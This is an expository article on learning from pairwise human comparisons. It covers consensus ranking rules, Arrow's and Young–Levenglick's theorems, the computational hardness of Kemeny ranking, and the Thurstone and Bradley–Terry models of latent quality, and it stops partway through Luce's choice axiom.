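# Learning from pairwise human comparisons: consensus rankings, latent quality and the prediction of future choices

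## What are pairwise comparison data, and what is asked of them?

Pairwise comparison data are records of choices between two things. A teacher picks the stronger of two essays, a taster chooses between two wines, or a chatbot user marks the better of two answers to the same question. A chess game produces the same kind of record, though the play decides the winner instead of a judge. Researchers collect data this way partly for convenience. Liu, Crispino and colleagues (2019) observe in *Model-based learning from preference data* that people often find it easier to compare two items than to put several in order at once.

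People ask three questions about such records: which single order of all the items best represents the judgements, how good each item is on a numerical scale, and how the next comparison will turn out. With tidy data, one answer more or less settles all three, which may be why people treat them as one question. Real data are often untidy, and then a method can do well on one question and badly on another.

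### The record and the table of wins

Each entry in the raw data records an evaluator (usually a person, sometimes a computer program), two items, and the evaluator's choice between them. A ranking of n items supplies n(n − 1)/2 entries, because it implies a choice for every pair, and these choices never contradict one another. But Liu and colleagues point out that evaluators who compare pairs directly may skip some pairs, and may contradict themselves by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

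Adding up the entries across evaluators gives a table of wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) uses c(i, j) for the number of times evaluators preferred item i to item j, m(i, j) = c(i, j) + c(j, i) for the number of times they compared the two, and w(i) for item i's total wins. A running example has three items, A, B and C, and 100 comparisons of each pair. A beats B 60–40, A beats C 60–40, and B beats C 90–10.

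| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 90 | 130 |
| C | 40 | 10 | – | 50 |

The win probability p(A, B) is the chance that an evaluator who compares A with B will choose A. The observed share, 60 out of 100, only estimates it. A hundred comparisons of two equally good items would split at least as unevenly as 60–40 about 6% of the time by chance. But the puzzles in this example do not come from small samples, so we can treat the three shares, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, as the true win probabilities.

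Which pairs the evaluators saw also matters. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. In the example it is a triangle. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) uses this graph to study how much data a method needs. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a real study usually compares only some of them. The graph must at least be connected, meaning that a path of comparisons leads from any item to any other. If the members of one chess club never play the members of another, the results can rank the players within each club, but they can't show whether the best player in one club is better than the best in the other.

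Most statistical analyses also assume that which items are compared is unrelated to how good they are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that the two may be correlated in real networks.

### Noise or disagreement?

Suppose 100 people each choose once between A and B, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. At least three explanations fit this result. Everyone may lean slightly towards A but waver, so that any one of them would pick A six times in ten if asked repeatedly. Or 60 people may firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Or 20 people may prefer A while the other 80 see no difference and pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties.

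Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between these three explanations. All three produce the same 60–40 split, so collecting more choices of the same kind does not help, but asking the same people twice does. In the wavering population, two answers from one person differ 48% of the time, as often as answers from two different people. In the firmly divided population, two different people still disagree 48% of the time, but each person always gives the same answer. The gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves therefore measures the lasting part of the disagreement. Repeated questions would not expose the people who picked at random, because their answers look much like those of waverers, but a "no preference" option would.

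The proof assumes that a person's second answer depends on their taste and not on their first answer. Anyone who remembers their first answer will break that assumption, and their preferences will look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues test their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory, so the work does not show how much real disagreement is of each kind.

This distinction determines how to treat the 40 votes for B. If they are noise, averaging removes it, but if they come from people who want something else, the average may describe nobody. The older tradition tends to treat such disagreement as noise. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the 1927 paper that founded the psychological side of the subject, began with a single observer who judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone would extend the method to a group only if the group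 "is not split in some curious way" over particular features of the items. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) still assumes one true order behind everybody's choices, and its more elaborate methods estimate how reliably each evaluator reports that order.

*NUTMEG* (2025) objects that a model that treats the consensus as correct and disagreement as error may throw out valid judgements from a minority. This looks like a serious worry for chatbot answers, since a preference for short answers, for example, is hard to call a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted by hand 100 randomly chosen cases of disagreement from each of two datasets, and found people divided over how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, when the chatbot should refuse, and matters of taste.

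None of this can be sorted out afterwards without the evaluators' identities, which collectors often did not keep. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of evaluators across four public collections of judgements on AI answers. Two were unusable because one gives only aggregated scores with no names or codes, and in the other no two people judged the same thing.

### An order

The first target is an order of all n items. Each item gets a rank from 1 to n, with no ties and no information about how far apart the items are. Three items can be ordered in six ways, and ten items in 3,628,800.

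What counts as an error depends on whether a true order exists. Cylinders of different weights have a true order, regardless of what people lifting them think. The usual measure of error is then the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that the proposed order puts the wrong way round. For three items it ranges from 0 to 3. Candidates in an election have no true order apart from what the voters want, so an order can be faulted only for contradicting the voters' judgements. Methods therefore need different justifications in the two cases, and one that recovers a true order well is not necessarily a fair way to settle a dispute.

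The problem of finding an order goes back to eighteenth-century France. In *On elections by ballot*, a memoir whose ideas he first presented to the Academy of Sciences in 1770, Borda imagined 21 electors choosing among three candidates. Eight electors put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins an ordinary vote. Yet 13 of the 21 prefer B to A, and 13 prefer C to A. Borda proposed having the electors judge the candidates "two by two", or rank them, which yields the same information, and then adding up each candidate's votes across all the pairings. C gets 26 votes, B 21 and A 16, which reverses the order from the ordinary vote.

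Condorcet answered in 1785 with an election of his own, which Barnett reproduces in *The French Connection*. The 81 ballots imply that A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, and that B beats C by 69 to 12. A wins both of its pairings, but B collects 109 votes across its pairings and A only 101, so Borda's method elects B. Condorcet considered this a defect in the method, which he attributed to "a celebrated Geometer" without naming him.

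The running example is similar in that A wins both of its pairings but B has the most wins. Whether A or B belongs at the top depends on which voting rule one accepts.

### A vector of scores

The second target is a latent score for each item. An order of A, B, C places A ahead of B but doesn't show by how much, while the difference between their scores does. Negahban and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting scores as well as an order, that scores convey how strong a preference is.

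The starting point here is Thurstone's paper. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, and he did so using the inconsistency in observers' choices. His law converts how often observers choose one specimen over another into a distance between the two. The specimens are far apart if observers choose one over the other 99% of the time, and close if they do so 55% of the time.

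A second approach came from chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, published in German in 1929 and in English in 2001, noted that counting wins works well enough if everyone plays everyone equally often and only a ranking is needed. Counting fails when a tournament breaks off early, because some players have then played more games than others. Zermelo gave each player an unknown strength and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (he dates the paper to 1928), describes how Zermelo tried this on the New York masters' tournament of 1924, and how the paper was then forgotten. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

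Only the differences between these scores affect who wins, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. The error is then the distance between the estimated list of scores and the true one. Negahban and colleagues use a version in which the scores are positive weights that sum to one, and measure the straight-line distance between the two lists.

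By that standard, an order can be perfect while the scores are badly off. Suppose the true scores of three items are 2, 1 and 0, and a method estimates 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Every pair is in the right order. But in the Bradley–Terry model, where the logistic function turns a score gap into a win probability, the top item beats the bottom one 88% of the time under the true scores and 55% under the estimates. Anyone using the estimates to decide whether the better item is worth twice the price would be misled. Conversely, nearly accurate scores can give the wrong order, because a tiny error is enough to swap two items that are almost equal.

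It is hard to say what "true score" means for something like handwriting, and Thurstone himself called his scale "at best an artificial construct". When nothing outside the comparisons fixes the scores, the practical test is whether one set of numbers can reproduce all the observed proportions. There is reason to doubt this in the running example. A beats B, so we would expect A to do at least as well against C as B does, but B beats C 90 times out of 100 and A beats C only 60 times out of 100. It is therefore unclear how far apart A, B and C should be on a single scale.

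### A probability for the next comparison

The third target is the probability that an evaluator will prefer one item to another in a future comparison. Evaluators may have compared the two items many times already, as in the 101st comparison of A with C, or never seen them together. The prediction may also be for a particular person. Liu and colleagues treat estimating each individual's preferences as a separate aim from finding a group's consensus. The consensus is of little use to a video service choosing what to recommend to one customer.

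A single outcome cannot show that such a forecast was wrong, because an evaluator may pick B even if A's chance of being chosen really is 60%. Errors show up over many comparisons, and a common measure of them is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If A's true chance is 60%, a forecaster who always gives A 60% has an average log loss of 0.67, while one who always gives A 90% averages 0.98, even though both correctly favour A.

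A forecaster can predict choices well without putting the items in a single order. In rock-paper-scissors, each item always beats one rival and loses to the other. A forecaster who has learned this will never be wrong, yet any order of the three contradicts at least one of the results. Fang and colleagues show the general limitation by counting parameters. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, but a model with one score per item has only n − 1 free parameters. For 100 items, 99 parameters must determine 4,950 probabilities. Having fewer parameters helps when data are scarce, since scores give a forecast even for pairs that no one has compared, but a list of scores cannot represent a cycle.

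Two groups of evaluators can also produce the same ranking while disagreeing on individual comparisons. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which crowd workers and screened experts judged the same pairs of answers from six AI models. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet their rankings of the six models were identical. The match was partly due to luck and the spacing between the models. Jha estimates that if ten models were evenly spread over the same range, a shift of the same size would displace at least one of them with probability 0.86. Even when the rankings match, knowing which group the next evaluator comes from may help a forecaster predict that evaluator's choice.

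In the running example, A against C is the hard case. Their direct comparisons suggest a 60% chance that A wins. But A also beats B, and B beats C nine times in ten, so a forecaster has to decide whether those 200 other comparisons justify a higher estimate.

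## How are conflicting comparisons turned into one consensus ranking?

Most methods for merging conflicting judgements into one order start from the majority relation. Item X beats item Y if evaluators chose X in more than half of the comparisons between the two. The majority margin is the number of choices for X minus the number for Y. In the running example, A beats both B and C by 20, and B beats C by 80. A is a Condorcet winner because it beats every other item, and the three majorities are all consistent with the order A, B, C.

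Sometimes no ranking agrees with every majority preference. Suppose three people rank three items from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking of the three items contradicts at least one of them.

So a consensus ranking rule must handle cycles. It must also specify whether a narrow majority counts as much as a wide one. Rules differ on this, which is why they give different results even in the running example, which has no cycle.

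### Four rules

Copeland's rule ranks items by their Copeland score, which *A Survey on Rank Aggregation* (2024) defines as the number of items an item beats minus the number that beat it. In the running example, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so the order is A, B, C. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because only it beats every other item. The drawbacks are that a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win, and that ties are common.

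Borda's rule ranks items by their average win probability against the others, called the Borda score. B's 130 wins out of 200 give it 0.65, A's 120 give it 0.60, and C's 50 give it 0.25, so the order is B, A, C. B comes first because it beats C so heavily, even though it loses to A.

People have long disputed whether this is a fault, and the example shows why. The counts could come from 100 voters, of whom 50 rank the items A, B, C, another 10 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Sixty of them think A is the best item, yet Borda's rule puts B first, which looks hard to defend. But 40 people put A last and only 10 put B last, so B has some claim to be the better compromise. Borda's rule never ranks a Condorcet winner last, because such an item wins more than half the time against each opponent, and so its Borda score is above 0.5, the average score of all the items.

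Kemeny's rule selects the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. If each evaluator supplies a full ranking, this is the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the evaluators' rankings. With three items, there are only six orders to check.

| Order | Judgements respected | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 210 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 190 | 110 |
| B, C, A | 170 | 130 |
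| A, C, B | 130 | 170 |
| C, A, B | 110 | 190 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 210 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) splits the number of judgements that an order contradicts into two parts. Any order must contradict at least the minority on each pair, which here means 40 + 40 + 10 = 90 judgements. Each majority that the order reverses then adds its margin to the total. A, B, C reverses none, so its total is 90. B, A, C reverses the majority for A over B, whose margin is 20, so its total is 110. If the majorities form no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them. Otherwise, it breaks the cycles by reversing the majorities with the smallest total margin.

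Maximal lotteries give each item a probability of being chosen instead of a place in an order, so they don't need to break the cycle. They are defined by a game in which two players each name an item, and each player's payoff is the majority margin of their own item over the other player's. A maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomise in this game, so no item has a positive average margin against an item drawn from it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty.

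A second example shows how much the rules can disagree. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times, and A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30 and C beats A 65–35.

| Rule | Running example | Example with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B, C | three-way tie |
| Borda | B, A, C | B first, A and C tied |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Maximal lottery | A with certainty | A 4/9, B 3/9, C 2/9 |

In the cycle, Kemeny's rule ranks A last, while the maximal lottery makes A the most likely choice. Kemeny's rule reverses the weakest majority, A over B, which puts A below B as well as C, which already beat it. In a three-item cycle, the maximal lottery gives each item a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the highest probability because the largest margin is B's win over C, the only item that beats A.

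Brandl, Brandt and Seedig gave the main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2016). They proved that, under mild technical conditions, this is the only random rule that meets two requirements. If two separate groups of voters produce the same lottery, the combined group must produce it too, and near-copies of an item must not distort the result. But a lottery leaves the result to chance, which many people would dislike in an election, and it does not rank the items that it never picks.

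None of the four rules accounts for how strongly people feel, so a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones and lower average utility.

### What a rule has to give up

In the running example, Borda's rule puts B first when C is included. If C is removed, nobody changes their mind about A and B, but the rule now puts A first because A beats B 60–40. Anyone who wants B to win therefore has a reason to nominate an item that B beats by a larger margin than A does.

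It would be good to have a rule on which such tricks never work. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no acceptable rule of this kind exists. In its standard form, Arrow's theorem concerns a finite group of voters, at least three items, and a rule that turns every possible collection of the voters' rankings into one ranking of the items, perhaps with ties. Suppose the rule meets two conditions:

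- If every voter puts X above Y, the resulting ranking also puts X above Y.
- The resulting order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where anyone places other items.

Then one of the voters is a dictator. Whenever that voter puts X above Y, so does the resulting ranking, whatever everyone else thinks.

Copeland's, Borda's and Kemeny's rules all meet the first condition and have no dictator, so each must violate the second, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kemeny's rule violates it in the example with a cycle. It ranks B above A, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A, but ranks A above B if C is removed.

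Kemeny's rule still satisfies a weaker kind of independence. Items that are next to each other in a Kemeny ranking would keep their order if all the other items were removed. If another order of that block contradicted fewer judgements, using it would improve the full ranking too, because only pairs within the block would change order. This guarantee doesn't apply to B and A in the cycle, because C is between them. It seems useful in practice, since removing the lowest few items from a Kemeny ranking cannot change the order of the items above them.

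Arrow's theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible collection of rankings. For some collections, following the majorities satisfies both of Arrow's conditions. Suppose the items lie along a line, such as political candidates from left to right, and each voter likes items less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the majority relation then contains no cycles, so it gives a consensus ranking.

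Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick came at the problem from the other side in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1978), by asking which properties single out one rule. They considered rules that take the number of voters who hold each strict ranking and return one or more consensus rankings, with more than one in case of a tie. They proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with all of these properties:

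- Neutrality: renaming the items renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have any consensus rankings in common, then the consensus rankings of the combined group are exactly the ones they have in common.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers X to Y, no consensus ranking puts Y immediately above X. If X and Y tie, swapping them wherever they are neighbours in a consensus ranking gives another consensus ranking.

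Borda's rule is neutral and consistent but lacks the Condorcet property, as its treatment of A and B shows. The theorem will therefore not persuade someone who thinks B should win. It does show that only one neutral rule both follows majorities between neighbours and respects agreement between groups.

The consistency in the theorem applies to whole rankings, not to winners. Two groups may both put A first but disagree further down, and their combined Kemeny ranking may then put something else first. Young and Levenglick proved that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has this problem. Borda's rule avoids it, because combining two groups' votes adds their Borda totals. This could be an advantage for an organisation that counts votes district by district.

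### Kemeny's rule as an estimate of the truth

The arguments so far treat the judgements as votes. Condorcet also thought of them as evidence about a true order, and this gives Kemeny's rule a quite different justification. Assume that each judgement is correct with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that errors are independent. If a proposed order agrees with k of the 300 judgements in the running example, the probability of the observed data under that order is

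p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k).

Because p is larger than 1 − p, this probability grows with k, so the maximum likelihood order is the one that agrees with the most judgements. This is the Kemeny ranking, and it is the same for any p above 0.5. For p = 0.6, the data are (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times as probable under A, B, C as under B, A, C, because A, B, C agrees with 20 more judgements.

Condorcet's account of the case of more than three candidates was so obscure that readers argued for two centuries about what he meant. Young worked out this reading in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) and also showed that the most probable order need not begin with the item most likely to be best. To find that item, one adds up, for each item, the probabilities of all the orders in which it comes first. When judgements are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the total is highest for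 the item with the highest Borda score.

In the table of six orders, the two that begin with A agree with 210 and 130 judgements, an average of 170. The two that begin with B agree with 190 and 170, an average of 180. When p is very close to one half, the higher average makes B more likely to be best. As p grows, the best-fitting order, A, B, C, increasingly outweighs the others, and A becomes more likely to be best. If all six orders were equally likely before the judgements, this change happens at p ≈ 0.5035. The best fit to these data is p = 0.7, since A, B, C agrees with 210 of the 300 judgements. At that value, A is much more likely than B to be best on Condorcet's assumptions.

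But those assumptions do not fit the example. If every judgement were right 70% of the time, each pair should split 70–30, give or take about 5. The actual splits are 60–40, 60–40 and 90–10. People generally make fewer mistakes when two items are far apart, and a model that allows for this may give a different order. The Bradley–Terry model, for instance, gives the Borda order (B, A, C) when evaluators have compared every pair equally often. For anyone who believes in a true order, much of the choice between Borda and Kemeny therefore depends on how evaluators make mistakes.

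The assumption of equal error rates also affects how to weight pairs when evaluators compared some more often than others. Kemeny's rule gives more weight to a pair with 1,000 comparisons than to a pair with 10. This makes sense if comparisons are evidence, since the larger sample is more informative. But if they are votes, and a researcher happened to show one pair more often, it may be fairer to use each pair's shares of wins instead of the counts.

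Condorcet's model lets a single evaluator give circular answers. Suppose we throw away any set of answers that contains a cycle and have the evaluator start again until the answers form a ranking. The rankings that come out follow the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, write the probability of a ranking r of n items as

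P(r) = exp(−(α/n) × d(r, ρ)) / Z,

where ρ is the consensus ranking, d is a distance between rankings, α measures how closely people cluster around the consensus, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With the Kendall tau distance, each extra pair on which someone departs from the consensus multiplies the probability by (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.7 and there are three items, a person reports the consensus ranking itself 43% of the time and its exact reverse 3% of the time. Neighbours in the consensus ranking come out in the right order 70% of the time, and the top and bottom items 81% of the time, because throwing away circular answers removes some of the worst mistakes.

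Z does not depend on ρ, so the maximum likelihood consensus is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings. With the Kendall tau distance, that is again the Kemeny ranking.

A full probability model can show how uncertain the consensus is, whereas a Kemeny ranking looks equally definite whether it beats the runner-up by one judgement or by a thousand. Vitelli and colleagues use such a model to simulate many plausible consensus rankings, from which they estimate, for example, the probability that an item belongs in the top five. Their method also works with pairwise comparisons in place of full rankings, by treating the rest of each person's ranking as missing data.

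### Finding the Kemeny ranking

Copeland and Borda scores need only one pass through the table of wins. Kemeny's rule is much harder to apply, because checking every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows, and twenty items already have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

Peters describes the task as a graph problem. For each pair of items, an arrow runs from the one the majority prefers to the other and is labelled with the margin. If the arrows form no cycles, the items can be ranked so that every arrow points forward. Otherwise some arrows have to point backwards, and the Kemeny ranking is the order in which the backward arrows have the smallest total margin. Computer scientists call the task of finding this order the minimum feedback arc set problem.

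Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. If an algorithm could find one in time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of items, it could be adapted to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two evaluators, since each one's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard with four, and left the case of three open. Peters settled that case in July 2026, showing that it is also hard. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found the proof, and Peters then simplified it with AI help. Madarasi (2026) independently reached the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The problem is now known to be hard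 for any fixed number of evaluators from three upwards.

Madarasi also showed that the problem is easy if more than two thirds of the evaluators agree on every pair, but NP-hard if the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less. Above two thirds, the majorities form an order, which is the only Kemeny ranking. They cannot form a cycle because each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in it. The three shares therefore add up to at most two, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. This result requires each evaluator to supply a full ranking. People who compare pairs one at a time can contradict themselves, and then even large majorities may form a cycle.

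NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem is much easier when the comparisons come from a true order with random errors. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the maximum likelihood order with high probability when evaluators compare every pair once and are right with a fixed probability above one half. Hard cases are more likely to come from real disagreement between evaluators than from careless errors.

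Small problems can be solved exactly. One method finds the best order of every subset of items, building larger subsets from smaller ones. For 20 items there are about a million subsets, which is manageable, but for 40 there are about a trillion. Another method uses a general-purpose optimiser, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair and a constraint that forbids each three-item cycle. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) gives an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially only in the square root of the total disagreement between the best ranking and the comparisons, so it is fast when evaluators mostly agree.

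Splitting the problem into parts first also helps. If every item in one group beats every item outside it, the whole group belongs at the top, and a solver can order the group and the remaining items separately. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) is one of several papers that use majorities in a similar way to shrink the search. However, *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) reports that exact methods still take a lot of computation for a few hundred items, especially when the judges disagree.

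Larger problems call for approximations, and some simple ones come with guarantees:

- Borda's order contradicts at most five times as many judgements as the Kemeny ranking when evaluators have compared every pair equally often, as Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved. In the running example it contradicts 110 against 90.
- Sorting by random pivots works by picking an item at random, putting the items that beat it above and the rest below, and repeating the process within each part. Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that, if all margins are equal, the result reverses on average at most three times as many majorities as the best order.
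- Minimising Spearman's footrule, the total number of places by which items move between rankings, costs at most twice the optimum, as *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) notes. The footrule distance is never less than the Kendall tau distance and never more than twice it.

These guarantees apply to the total disagreement between the ranking and the comparisons, and don't ensure that a Condorcet winner is ranked first. Among the fast methods that *Robust large-scale approximate solutions* reviews, only Copeland's method always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

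*How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed tolerance, such as 1%, the scheme finds an order whose total disagreement with the comparisons exceeds the minimum by no more than that tolerance, in time that grows as a power of the number of items. The running time rises so steeply as the tolerance shrinks that the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest.

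The scheme also needs data on every pair. *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) requires the total weight of evidence on each pair to lie between two fixed positive bounds. Roughly speaking, an item that has been compared with all the others can be placed fairly well from its results against a random sample of them.

### When most pairs have never met

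Borda's and Copeland's rules are less reliable when evaluators have compared only some of the pairs, since an item may then have a good record because it faced weak opponents. Fang and colleagues point out that such counting methods don't use indirect comparisons, such as the evidence about how A compares with C that comes from their results against B. Kemeny's rule still makes sense because it ignores pairs that nobody compared, but good approximations become much harder to find.

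Computer scientists usually study this case as the maximum acyclic subgraph problem. Each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser, and the aim is to find an order in which as many arrows as possible point forward. Maximising the number of judgements the order agrees with gives the same best order as minimising the number it contradicts, but the choice of measure matters when evaluating approximations. If the best order agrees with 99% of judgements and an algorithm finds one that agrees with 98%, the algorithm's order has almost as many agreements as the best one but twice as many errors.

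For any order, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (2008) that no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than half if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Under that conjecture, for any constant γ above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish data in which some order agrees with at least a fraction 1 − γ of the comparisons from data in which no order agrees with more than 1/2 + γ. For example, even if some order agrees with 99% of the comparisons, a fast algorithm cannot be sure of finding one that agrees with more than 51%. The same theorem rules out a fast algorithm that always keeps the number of contradicted comparisons within a constant factor of the minimum.

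The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a labelling puzzle. Each point in a network needs a label from a fixed list, and each line between two points has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. According to the conjecture, if the list is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. Many results about approximation relied on the conjecture, and experts disagreed about whether it was true.

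*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem of Guruswami and colleagues therefore no longer depends on an unproved conjecture, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on the trivial one half. The best earlier result that did not rely on the conjecture, from *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner, 2013), showed only that guaranteeing more than 14/15, or about 93%, of the best possible score is NP-hard.

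The proof also applies to more complex judgements, such as "X belongs somewhere between Y and Z". The journal version of *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011) had extended the theorem to every problem in which each judgement restricts the order of a fixed number of items. For all of these problems, a random order is now known to be about as good as any fast algorithm can guarantee.

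The result covers the worst possible sets of comparisons, so it is less discouraging for real data than it may sound. An older algorithm still helps if conflicts are rare enough. *Approximation algorithms for satisfiable and nearly satisfiable ordering CSPs* (Makarychev, 2026) states that if the best order of n items contradicts a fraction ε of the comparisons, the algorithm's order contradicts at most a constant times ε × log n × log log n. For 1,000 items, log n × log log n is about 13. Leaving the constant aside, one conflict in 1,000 comparisons could become 13, which is tolerable, but one in 20 could become 13 in 20, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful.

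Algorithms can also do better when each item appears in only a few comparisons. Guruswami and colleagues cite two examples. Berger and Shor's algorithm exceeds one half by an amount proportional to 1/√d when no item appears in more than d comparisons, and Newman's achieves 8/9 of the best possible score when d is three.

With so few comparisons, however, a ranking's agreement with nearly all of them proves very little. If evaluators have compared only A with C and B with C, and C lost both times, then the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C fit the data equally well. More generally, if the comparison graph is connected but has only n − 1 lines, with one judgement on each, some ranking agrees with every judgement, even if the evaluators answered at random.

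## How are latent quality scores inferred?

Statisticians infer latent scores from choices by assuming that each item has a fixed quality, that evaluators perceive this quality with some random error, and that they pick whichever item seems better at the time. The kind of error statisticians assume determines how a share of wins converts into a gap between scores.

### From noisy impressions to win probabilities

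Thurstone assumed normal errors, which follow the bell curve. Suppose an evaluator's impression of item i is its latent score s(i) plus a normal error with standard deviation σ(i). The evaluator prefers i to j if the impression of i is higher. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so

p(i, j) = Φ((s(i) − s(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)² − 2rσ(i)σ(j))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and r is the correlation between the two errors.

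This general law has many unknowns. Even if r is the same for every pair, n items bring 2n − 1 unknowns, and the data supply only n(n − 1)/2 observed shares, so the problem has no solution with fewer than five items. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all the errors have the same standard deviation and are uncorrelated. With that standard deviation as the unit, the law becomes

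s(i) − s(j) = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p(i, j)).

A 60% share then means a gap of 0.36, and a 90% share means a gap of 1.81. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but "Thurstone's model" now usually means Case V.

Assuming zero correlation is harmless. An evaluator in a generous mood thinks better of both items, which doesn't affect the choice between them. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that Case V gives the same predictions whatever correlation the errors share. Assuming equal standard deviations is more serious. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens of increasing quality, each with errors one and a half times as large as those of the specimen below it. People prefer the middle specimen to the worst 71% of the time, and the best to the middle one equally often. Case V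 would therefore make the two gaps in quality equal, but the upper gap is one and a half times as large as the lower.

The Bradley–Terry model comes from replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, with a longer tail of high values. Let v(i) = exp(s(i)) be the strength of item i. The chance that an evaluator's impression of i falls below x is then exp(−v(i) × exp(−x)). The evaluator prefers i if the impression of i has some value x and the impression of j falls below x. To find the probability of this, we multiply the density of i's impression at x by the chance that j's is lower, which gives

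v(i) × exp(−x) × exp(−(v(i) + v(j)) × exp(−x)),

and add up over all values of x. This expression is v(i)/(v(i) + v(j)) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength v(i) + v(j). The area under any density is one, so

p(i, j) = v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Hamilton and colleagues collect many other derivations of this formula. In one, two teams score at random at rates v(i) and v(j), and the first to score wins.

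If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its error will be roughly normal, as in Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, the error will usually be close to a Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The choice makes little difference in practice because, with suitable scaling, the two models' win probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. The relative difference is largest for rare upsets. For example, an underdog with a 1 in 740 chance of winning under Thurstone's model has a chance of about 1 in 170 under Bradley–Terry.

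Pairwise comparisons cannot show that errors follow the Gumbel distribution, because other distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, as Yellott found. Only the Gumbel distribution gives probabilities that also satisfy Luce's choice axiom when people choose among three items.

### Choosing from more than two items

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming anything about impressions. His choice axiom relates choices from a large set of items to choices from a smaller one. Let P(i | T) be the probability of choosing item i from a set T. For any smaller set S that contains i and is part of T,

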